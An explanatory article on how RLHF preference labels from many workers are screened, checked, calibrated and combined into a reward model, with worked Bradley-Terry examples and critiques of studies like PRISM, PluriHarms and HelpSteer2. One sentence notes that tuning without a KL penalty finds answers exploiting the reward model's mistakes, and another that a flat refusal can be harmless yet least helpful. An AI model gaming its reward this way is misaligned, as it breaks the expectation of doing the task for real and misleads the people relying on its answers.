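# How preference labels from many workers are combined and calibrated, and whose preferences a reward model learns

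## How people's preference labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's opinions of its answers. A model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives, which is not the same as answering a question. Nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer good, but people can pick the better of two answers. RLHF turns many of these choices into a number that a computer can optimize. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and it is still one stage in training chat models, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can check.

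Labelers are the people a developer pays or recruits to judge model responses (the literature also calls them annotators, raters, crowdworkers or contractors). A preference label is one labeler's record of which of two responses to a prompt is better. A reward model is trained on those labels to give any response a numerical score. Combining the labels into a single score is more than a clerical step, because the dozens or hundreds of labelers differ in care, in taste and in how they use a rating scale.

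### One prompt from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

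The label records only that preference. GPT-4's answer was up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't record which of these qualities led to the preference. To learn to reward accuracy rather than length, the reward model has to rely on the pattern across many other comparisons.

To build the reward model, a developer usually takes a language model that has already practiced on example answers, removes the last layer (the part that predicts the next word) and puts in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Training then needs a rule connecting two scores to one person's choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

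P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

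Some values, using natural logarithms:

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Suppose the untrained reward model gives "Jacob Zuma" 0.4 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.1. The gap is −0.3, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice, the Ramaphosa answer, is 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises the Ramaphosa answer's score and lowers the other. The size of the adjustment is 1 minus the predicted probability, so the scores barely change if the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap, and change a lot if it ranks the pair wrongly. As a side effect, a labeler who carelessly picks the worse answer in an obvious comparison causes close to the largest possible adjustment.

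(Readers who look up the loss should watch for a misprint. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print it as log(1 + e^(r_chosen − r_rejected)), with the two scores the wrong way round. Minimizing that would teach the model to score the rejected answer higher. The correct version is log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which equals −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected); Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives both forms correctly.)

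The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore shifted all scores so that the answers written by their own labelers averaged zero.

The last step is to tune the language model. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Without a constraint, this process finds answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, tuning maximizes the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution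 of answers has moved from the original one. A larger τ keeps the tuned model closer to the original. During tuning, the reward model's scores take the place of labelers' judgments. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts labeled by a team of around 40 contractors, and it supplied the rewards for tuning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known method for this, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It needs the same labels, so most of the questions about combining them still apply.

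### What a labeler records

The simplest judgment is a choice between two responses. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes the common variations. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, also lets them declare a tie. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight levels, an even number, so labelers had no midpoint to choose. Labelers can also judge responses one at a time, with a thumbs up or down, a rating from 1 to 5, or, in some projects, a slider from 0 to 100.

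Asking labelers to rank several responses produces more comparisons than asking them to judge one pair at a time. OpenAI showed its labelers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked them to rank the responses. Four responses contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so one person's ranking yields up to 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, so counting them can overstate how much human judgment a dataset contains. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it memorized the training data at the expense of new cases. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

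Most of this detail never reaches the reward model. Training usually reduces every judgment to a chosen and a rejected response, so "much better" and "barely better" become the same label. Ratings can lose detail too, as in one recipe that pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Meta tried to keep the strength of preference in its Llama 2 reward model by including a margin m in the loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m). In Lambert's example, a response rated 5 is paired with one rated 2, for a margin of 3. With that margin, a score gap of 2 gives a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.13, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

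Asking labelers only which of two responses is better has one advantage over asking for ratings when many people are involved. A generous labeler may rate the two responses 5 and 4, and a harsh one may rate them 3 and 2, but both prefer the first.

### Overlap, and why one label each is still aggregation

Overlap is the number of labelers who judge the same comparison. An overlap of three allows a majority vote but costs three times as much per comparison, which is why most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one person. Ouyang and colleagues listed this as a limitation, since repeated labels would have helped them find where their contractors disagreed.

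Training a reward model combines labelers' preferences even when each comparison has only one label. Suppose ten prompts ask for advice about a sore back in slightly different words. Each comes with a blunt answer and a cautious one, and each goes to a different labeler. Seven labelers choose the cautious answer and three choose the blunt one. The reward model gets no information about who labeled which pair. If it treats the ten pairs as alike, the average loss is lowest when it predicts a probability of 0.7 for the cautious answer, which means a score gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85. Ten labelers splitting seven to three on a single pair would have produced the same gap.

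So pooling, which means training one reward model on everyone's labels without recording who gave which, is itself a way of combining people. It works across comparisons instead of within them, and a developer can adopt it without ever having decided to. (What happens to the three who liked the blunt answer is a longer story.)

### Measuring how far labelers agree

Where the overlap is two or more, a developer can check whether labelers agree. Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labelers give the same label; with more labelers, the usual figure is the average over all pairs of them. It flatters everybody, because two people tossing coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Chance-corrected statistics take the luck out. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general form, called kappa:

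κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues called quite high. If chance agreement is one half, κ = (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. Labelers whom OpenAI hired separately, and who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.55 under the same assumption.

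Cohen's kappa, the most common version for two people, calculates p_e from how often each person uses each answer. In a medical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, one obstetrician called 30% of fetal heart traces abnormal and another 45%. They agreed on 85% of the traces and would have agreed on 52% by chance alone, so kappa is 0.69.

Correcting for chance agreement can mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose two labelers each flag 5% of responses as violent and agree on 92% of all responses. Chance agreement is already 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16, even though the labelers differ on just 8% of responses. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI models used as safety judges, reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures. The problem is smaller when labelers choose between two responses, provided the developer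 shuffles which response appears on which side.

Krippendorff's alpha serves a similar purpose for messier data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labelers, and on an ordered scale it can count close ratings as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. It also allows for missing labels and different numbers of labels per person, which is why *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it for crowdsourced work.

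In content analysis, the field that alpha comes from, researchers as a rule of thumb rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or above and discard data below about 0.67. Preference labels can fall well short of that standard. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people each judged the same 400 comparisons of dialogues about dementia care, and alpha was 0.59. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, had three people choose between responses. Two of the three pairs of people agreed on 61.2% and 62.6% of choices, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.23. The third pair agreed on 49.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from random choices.

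Both papers attribute the low figures to real differences of opinion, and *AttuneBench* adds that the two labelers who agreed least also differed most demographically. That may be right, but three people are far too few to show it, and kappa can be low either because labelers hold different values or because one of them has stopped reading. Much of the dispute over how to combine labels depends on which of these causes a developer assumes. It makes sense to remove disagreement if it is error, but if it is opinion, removing it discards what the labelers were hired to provide.

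### Three meanings of "calibrate"

Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers collect preference data from groups of people and that the data is "sometimes calibrated across per-labelor [sic] distributions", by a process "not always documented or shared". They cited no example and didn't define "calibrated", which people who work with preference data use for three unrelated things.

One kind of calibration is training labelers to a common standard before they label. Lambert describes a typical data contract with six weeks of deliveries, in which the first weeks are for "further calibration". During those weeks, the developer and the vendor narrow down the goals and the method, and they expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. OpenAI's written instructions, onboarding process and shared chat room for labelers' questions served the same purpose.

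Another kind of calibration, scale calibration, adjusts ratings after they are collected. If one labeler's ratings average 6 out of 7 and another's average 4, a 5 is below average for the first and above average for the second. A developer may want to correct for that difference before combining their ratings. "Per-labeler distributions" most naturally refers to this kind of calibration.

Statisticians use "calibration" differently, to mean that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted odds that a labeler will prefer the higher-scored one. If the model assigns a gap of 0.85 to each of a thousand new comparisons, labelers should choose the higher-scored response in about 700 of them. If they choose it in only 600, the model is overconfident, even if the labelers were well trained and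 their scales were carefully adjusted.

### The order of the decisions

A developer must first decide who labels and to what standard, because no later correction can add the judgment of people who were never asked. If several labelers see the same comparison, the developer needs a rule for combining their answers. If only one labeler sees each comparison, the developer pools the labels instead. The next decision is whether all labelers should count equally. Weighting them by reliability requires a labeler ID, a stable code that links all of one person's labels, and something to check those labels against, such as other people's answers to the same comparisons. If the labels are ratings, the developer must also decide whether to adjust for how each person uses the scale. Whatever the developer chooses, the reward model returns one score per response, which leaves open what a single score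 can represent when the labelers wanted different things.

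## Choosing, screening and training the labelers

Suppose a hundred people apply for work judging advice about sore backs. All of them are careful, but seventy prefer the cautious answer and thirty the blunt one. The developer's researchers prefer caution too, and they hire only the applicants who mostly agree with them on a test. Sixty of the applicants who prefer the cautious answer pass, and ten of those who prefer the blunt one. With labels from all hundred applicants, the cautious answer would have led by a score gap of about 0.85, as in the earlier seven-to-three split. With labels from the seventy who passed, it leads by log(60/10), or about 1.79. Screening has more than doubled the gap before anyone has chosen a rule for combining labels, and nothing in the finished dataset shows this.

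### Two hiring policies from 2022

To choose labelers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI team (Ouyang and colleagues) compared applicants' rankings with the researchers' own and set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Applicants also flagged sensitive text, wrote answers to sensitive prompts for the researchers to grade, and rated their own ability to spot speech that would offend particular groups. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) collects these details. Ouyang and colleagues described the model as aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

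Earlier OpenAI projects had the same aim. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained their labelers with written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, who were training a model to write summaries, defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments".

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote that they didn't aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let labelers interpret the words for themselves. Anthropic picked labelers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It didn't filter them on agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor.

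The two policies put different people at risk. A careful labeler who likes blunt advice might fail OpenAI's test and would have had no trouble at Anthropic. Someone who writes lively prompts and then skims the responses might get through at Anthropic and would probably have failed at OpenAI. (Both policies are from 2022, and neither is a guide to what the companies do now.)

A developer who leaves words undefined still decides much of what labelers judge by choosing the question. Anthropic used two tasks. In one, labelers asked the model for help and chose the better response. In the other, they tried to provoke it into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. A flat refusal, for instance, can be the most harmless response available and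 also the least helpful.

Labelers still have plenty of discretion within a task. OpenAI told its labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that labelers can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. "Helpful" alone could mean informative to one labeler, comforting to another and practical to a third. Even if all three agree completely about which responses are informative, comforting or practical, they can give different labels because they interpret "helpful" differently. A developer who sees only the labels may mistake this for a clash of values. A clearer instruction would fix the problem, but collecting more labels under the same instruction would not.

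### What the labelers are for

Whether it was a mistake to reject the applicants who liked blunt advice depends on what the developer wanted labelers for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment, answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every comparison. They may give evidence about a fact (is this dose correct?) or about what a community thinks (would people here find this offensive?). Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks they are wrong.

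| Role | Whom to hire | How to check their work | What to do with a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who answer as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' answers and with each other | Take the majority; treat the rest as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement with each other | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the share who chose each response |
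| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Needs a separate argument about fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

What the seven-to-three split over the sore back means depends on why the ten labelers were hired. If they were hired to extend the designers' judgment, the three guessed wrong, and a majority vote corrects them. If they were hired to show what the public thinks, the split itself is the finding, and a majority vote discards it. If they were there as representatives, the seven may prevail, but only because the three had the same chance of being picked and heard.

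Coyne calls mixing authority and extension flatly inconsistent. Representatives have authority only if they are independent of the designers, and a developer removes that independence by hiring for agreement, training people on worked examples and overruling odd answers. Extension and evidence usually clash too, because they give the labeler two standards. A labeler who finds a joke harmless but expects the company to object has to choose between them. They don't clash when the company wants to follow an outside standard, such as what the community finds offensive, because labelers then serve the company by tracking the community. Evidence and authority can coexist, as they do in a jury, whose verdict carries weight partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the jurors were chosen.

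Under this scheme, OpenAI used its InstructGPT labelers as extensions of the researchers and Anthropic used its labelers as sources of evidence, but Coyne finds one practice in each project that doesn't fit. OpenAI asked labelers about spotting offensive speech, a qualification that matters for people giving evidence but that people imitating the researchers wouldn't need. Anthropic kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, through which the researchers' opinions could reach labelers who were supposed to judge independently.

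The label "evidence" fits Anthropic's labelers less well than "extension" fits OpenAI's. Bai and colleagues appealed to the wisdom of the crowd, but they hoped varied data would be as good value for money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. A team could make that budget argument without having decided what role its labelers should play. Neither company's labelers had authority in Coyne's sense, because neither company chose them to represent the public.

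Coyne proposes splitting the overall verdict into separate questions and having different people answer them, instead of asking one group of labelers for everything. A developer could settle tone by its own taste, ask people with medical knowledge about doses, sample a community about offensiveness, and let a representative panel decide whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. This costs more, and Coyne concedes that someone still has to decide how much each part counts when they conflict.

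### Test questions, repeats and bonuses

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of a labeler who sometimes doesn't read the responses. With probability η (eta), the labeler looks carefully and chooses response A with probability p, the share of the population who would choose it. Otherwise the labeler flips a coin.

P(labeler chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If 90% of people would choose A, a labeler who is careful 80% of the time and flips a coin otherwise will choose A with probability 0.82. The score gap a reward model would learn then falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Coin-flipping shrinks gaps but doesn't reverse them, whereas hiring labelers who agree with the researchers can reverse them if the researchers side with a minority.

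The usual way to catch a careless labeler is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons. In the model, the two agree with probability

P(agrees with expert) = (1 + cη)/2

where c runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the expert's preferences match a careful labeler's. Since c and η are multiplied together, a low score can come from either. A labeler who is always careful but has somewhat different tastes (η = 1, c = 0.4) agrees with the expert 70% of the time and misses a 75% cut-off like OpenAI's. A labeler who shares the expert's tastes but flips a coin on every fifth comparison (η = 0.8, c = 0.7) agrees 78% of the time and passes.

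Experts also have to check many judgments per labeler. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an inspector would need between 100 and 500 of a labeler's judgments to tell good work from bad with reasonable confidence. That is a best case, because it assumes the inspector knows what share of the population would choose each response. So many are needed because most comparisons in those datasets are close calls, on which careful labelers and people choosing at random produce similar labels. On the fourth dataset, where most of the answers were clear, far fewer checks were enough. A company that can afford to have experts inspect hundreds of judgments per labeler could have the experts do the labeling instead, though their work would also need checking.

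Liu and colleagues propose showing each labeler some comparisons twice. The labeler's tastes then drop out, because the comparison is between the labeler and the same labeler on another occasion:

P(same answer twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

The term δ (delta) accounts for honest wavering, since even a fully careful labeler gives two different answers with probability δ/2. This creates the same kind of ambiguity as before. A labeler who never wavers but is careful only 80% of the time repeats 90% of their answers, and so does one who is always careful but has a δ of 0.2. The developer therefore has to assume a value for δ to work out η.

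Repeating comparisons can also fail to catch lazy labelers who follow a consistent rule. Someone who always picks the longer response will give the same answer each time, and so will someone who always picks the response on the left, unless the developer swaps the sides.

Another approach is to plant comparisons with known answers, called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, require that the answer be close to certain and that the question look like the rest of the work. As candidates, they take the comparisons where an existing reward model's predicted probability is furthest from one half. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

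They then tested the idea on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine decided whether they got a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 people those two looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two carried an extra sentence saying that this was an attention check and which response to select. (In at least one case the sentence told people to select the harmful response, in a task about picking the safer one.)

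| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven: missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated people somewhat better, which makes sense because a skimmer can spot an announced check. The evidence is thin, though. Someone guessing at random passes two questions a quarter of the time. Everyone was offered the bonus, so we can't tell from the experiment whether paying for correct answers made anyone more careful. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show how well golden questions predict a labeler's work on less clear comparisons.

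Letting a reward model pick the test questions is also somewhat circular, because the model learned from earlier labelers and new labelers' answers have to match its own for them to get paid. This is probably harmless on a question about bullying a classmate. But if the model is confidently wrong, or confidently reflects one group's taste, the test passes that error or taste on to the next group of labelers. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidate questions, which helps as long as the experts don't all share that taste.

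The form of the bonus also matters. An all-or-nothing bonus gives labelers a reason to do just enough to earn it. Pay can instead rise steadily with the share of checks passed. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares both schemes with an ideal in which the company can see effort directly. With n checks, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. If those rates held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size under the all-or-nothing bonus and to 25% under proportional pay. The result depends on assumptions about labelers, such as a dislike of risk, and does not establish that the checks measure the right thing.

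### When there is no settled preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think honest wavering is a much bigger problem than the term δ implies, and they draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 Converse reported that on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues separate stable preferences, which survive repetition and rewording, from preferences that people construct on the spot out of whatever catches their attention. A third kind of response, the "non-attitude", has no preference behind it, and the person answers only because the task requires an answer. The fourth category covers failures of the task itself, such as when a labeler misreads a response.

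Their first dataset is PRISM, where people scored models' responses from 1 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs in which one person had scored responses to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683. In about half of the 136, the responses were different, and people may score different responses differently, so this isn't a 20% rate of self-contradiction. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, the same response and the same model. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer balanced or evasive.

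Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The non-attitudes included all 18 of the greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, largely because their rules treat a wild swing in scores on a trivial exchange as a sign of a non-attitude. A tired person clicking at random would produce the same scores. The 44 were also chosen for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes or constructed preferences are.

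A true non-attitude may do little damage to a reward model trained on comparisons. If nobody has a preference between two polite greetings, the model learns from random labels to score them about equally, which is correct. Labels do more harm when they follow something irrelevant, such as the wording of a prompt.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has better evidence on that. A hundred people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be the same request in different words:

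| Pair of equivalent prompts | Average harm ratings | Labelers whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

This is the best available test of whether inconsistency comes from carelessness or from hard questions. Someone rating at random would be about as erratic on the easy pair as on the technical ones, so random clicking can account for perhaps 5 of the 24 points on the reactor prompts. Most of the rest probably comes from people who don't know how dangerous "manipulating boron levels" is and go by how alarming the sentence sounds. (People may also skim technical prompts more than easy ones, and the data can't exclude that.)

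More labelers would help when people's swings cancel out, as they did on the security pair. On the reactor pair, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and a larger crowd would only measure that error more precisely. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reasonable person might think that a request to ignore the alarms is worse than the other reactor prompt.

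The paper's abstract says that removing inconsistent labelers flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. These claims are widely repeated, but the body of the paper doesn't support either figure well. The 13.19 points are the difference in average rating between the more consistent half of the labelers and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points. For the flips, an appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five labelers per prompt and took a majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 prompts flipped when the labelers came only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. The paper doesn't show how these counts become 18.6%. The 11 flips with inconsistent labelers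 suggest that some verdicts were close enough to change with almost any subset of labelers.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it doesn't use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each labeler and theme they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that labeler's ratings

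A value near 1 means that the labeler's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts within a theme differ and should get different ratings. A labeler who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95, including a question about which household items to keep out of reach, looks very consistent, while one who reads each prompt closely enough to tell a worried parent from a person in danger looks inconsistent and, on average, more lenient. That could produce the paper's main finding, a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating, even if every labeler's preferences were stable. A developer who filtered on this measure might remove the labelers who read most closely.

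Even so, the paper gives little evidence that a few bad workers cause the inconsistency. Age, politics, education and personality measures barely predicted who was inconsistent. In the statistical model for PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for over four times as much variance as differences between labelers (0.036 against 0.008), though some of the variance between themes will come from some themes having more varied prompts. There was also no separate cluster of bad labelers to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting people by consistency would improve the reward model.

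Their practical advice is easier to accept than their main figures. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which adds about $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate consistency, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats and a true consistency rate of 90%, the standard error is nearly 7 percentage points, so a good labeler could easily score 80%. Pooling the repeats across labelers gives a more reliable estimate of which kinds of question labelers in general answer inconsistently. For those questions, they recommend more specific instructions and an "unsure" option that labelers can choose without losing pay.

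## Combining several labels on the same comparison

Suppose five labelers judge the same two responses. Three choose A and two choose B. The developer has to put these five labels into a form the Bradley-Terry loss can use, and the main decision is how to treat the two labels for B.

A majority vote records one label, "A chosen", and drops the rest. If d is A's score minus B's, the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so training always rewards a larger gap. The developer could instead keep all five labels as separate training examples. The total loss is then

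−3 log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = 3/5, at a gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A soft label replaces the five examples with a single one whose target is 0.6:

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

This is one fifth of the previous loss, so the same gap fits best.

| Gap between A and B | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
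| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

Other rules are simpler. The developer can pick one of the five labels at random, which gives A three times in five. A unanimity rule discards the comparison because the workers disagree. Averaging the five choices gives the soft label of 0.6 again, and rounding that average gives A. Some developers first drop outliers by keeping only the three most similar labels, which here changes the 3-to-2 split into three votes for A and none against.

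### The same rules over many comparisons

Reward models generalize across similar comparisons, so the effect of a rule for combining labels depends on more than the vote on a single comparison. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer cautious advice to blunt advice, and a different five judge each of many similar comparisons. The majority will favor caution in about 68% of the comparisons, because majority voting amplifies a lead. The reward gap that best fits the majority labels is then about 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the individual labels.

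Keeping only unanimous comparisons amplifies the lead much more. All five labelers choose caution in 7.8% of comparisons and bluntness in 1.0%. The developer discards the other 91%, and caution wins the remaining comparisons by nearly eight to one, for a gap of 2.03. Before rounding, this is exactly five times the single-labeler gap of 0.41. With n labelers, it would be n times that gap.

| Rule | What a 3-to-2 vote contributes | Gap learned when 60% of labelers prefer A |
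|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for A | 0.77 |
| Every label kept | Three labels for A, two for B | 0.41 |
| Soft label, or unrounded average | One label of 0.6 | 0.41 |
| One label at random | A with probability 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Three most similar labels | One label for A | 0.77 |
| Unanimous comparisons only | Nothing | 2.03 |

(These figures assume that labelers judge independently and that the reward model treats the comparisons as alike.)

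A developer who pays for more labels per comparison and then takes the majority vote exaggerates the gap more. With three labelers per comparison, the gap would have been 0.61.

If caution is medically correct and the 40% of labels against it are mistakes, the larger gap that majority voting produces is closer to the truth. But majority voting is a poor way to correct for careless labeling. In the earlier example, where labelers flip a coin on every fifth comparison, a majority vote of five would produce a gap of 3.09, well above the 2.20 that careful labelers would have given.

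Keeping every label and using a soft label give the same gap on one comparison, but they can weight comparisons differently. If the developer keeps every label, a comparison with five labels counts five times and one with three labels counts three times. If the developer asks for extra labels only when the first few labelers disagree, the most disputed comparisons get the most weight. With soft labels, each comparison counts once unless the developer decides otherwise. Five labels arguably deserve more weight than three because they measure the split better, but even five measure it only roughly. If the population is evenly divided, five labelers will split 3 to 2, one way or the other, 62.5% of the time.

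### Averages and outliers

Averaging can give a different result from majority vote when labels record the strength of a preference. For example, on a scale from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), three labelers might slightly prefer A and give −1, while two strongly prefer B and give 3. The majority favors A, but the average is 0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for B. Averaging lets two people with strong views outweigh three with weak ones, which is reasonable if "much better" means the same thing to all five. Dropping outliers leaves the three −1s, which are the most similar labels, so A wins again.

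Nvidia combined averaging with outlier removal in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). Three labelers rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their ratings differed by more than 2, two more labelers rated that response. Nvidia then kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those still differed by more than 2 for either response, it dropped the prompt, which removed about 10% of the samples.

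Suppose the first three ratings are 4, 4 and 0, and the two extra labelers give 0 and 1. The three closest ratings are 0, 0 and 1, which average to 0 after rounding. The average of all five would round to 2, and the majority rating among the first three labelers was 4. When labelers split into two groups, this rule produces a label from the group that is larger or whose ratings are closer together.

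Nvidia's vendor, Scale AI, also removed labelers who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. The filtering excluded about half of the annotations. Wang and colleagues recognized that some of the differences came from taste and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a companion dataset, recorded direct preferences on the scale from −3 to 3, with no zero, so labelers couldn't declare a tie. It again kept the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded. It dropped the 10% of comparisons where the three labels were more than 2 apart and the 22% where the average rounded to 0.

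In practice, this averaging keeps a comparison with three remaining labels only if all three agree on the winner, though dissenting labels may already have been removed. Three labels on this scale can disagree about the winner and still be within 2 points of each other only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0, so the comparison is dropped. Oddly, this means that labels of −1, −1 and 1 lead to exclusion despite a two-thirds majority, while −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1 produce a label for the first response with only a 60% majority, because the two dissenting labels are removed first.

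After this filtering, the agreement statistic (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones) rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Because the rule selects labels that agree with each other, agreement would have risen even if every labeler had chosen at random. Wang and colleagues nevertheless took the increase as a sign of reliable data.

The performance of reward models trained on the data is better evidence. The HelpSteer2 team trained the same base model on different datasets and tested the results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for Anthropic's older preference data and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had one labeler per response. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labelers too, so the combination rule may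 explain little of the improvement. RewardBench also designates one response in each pair as better, so it can't show what filtering does to comparisons on which reasonable people differ.

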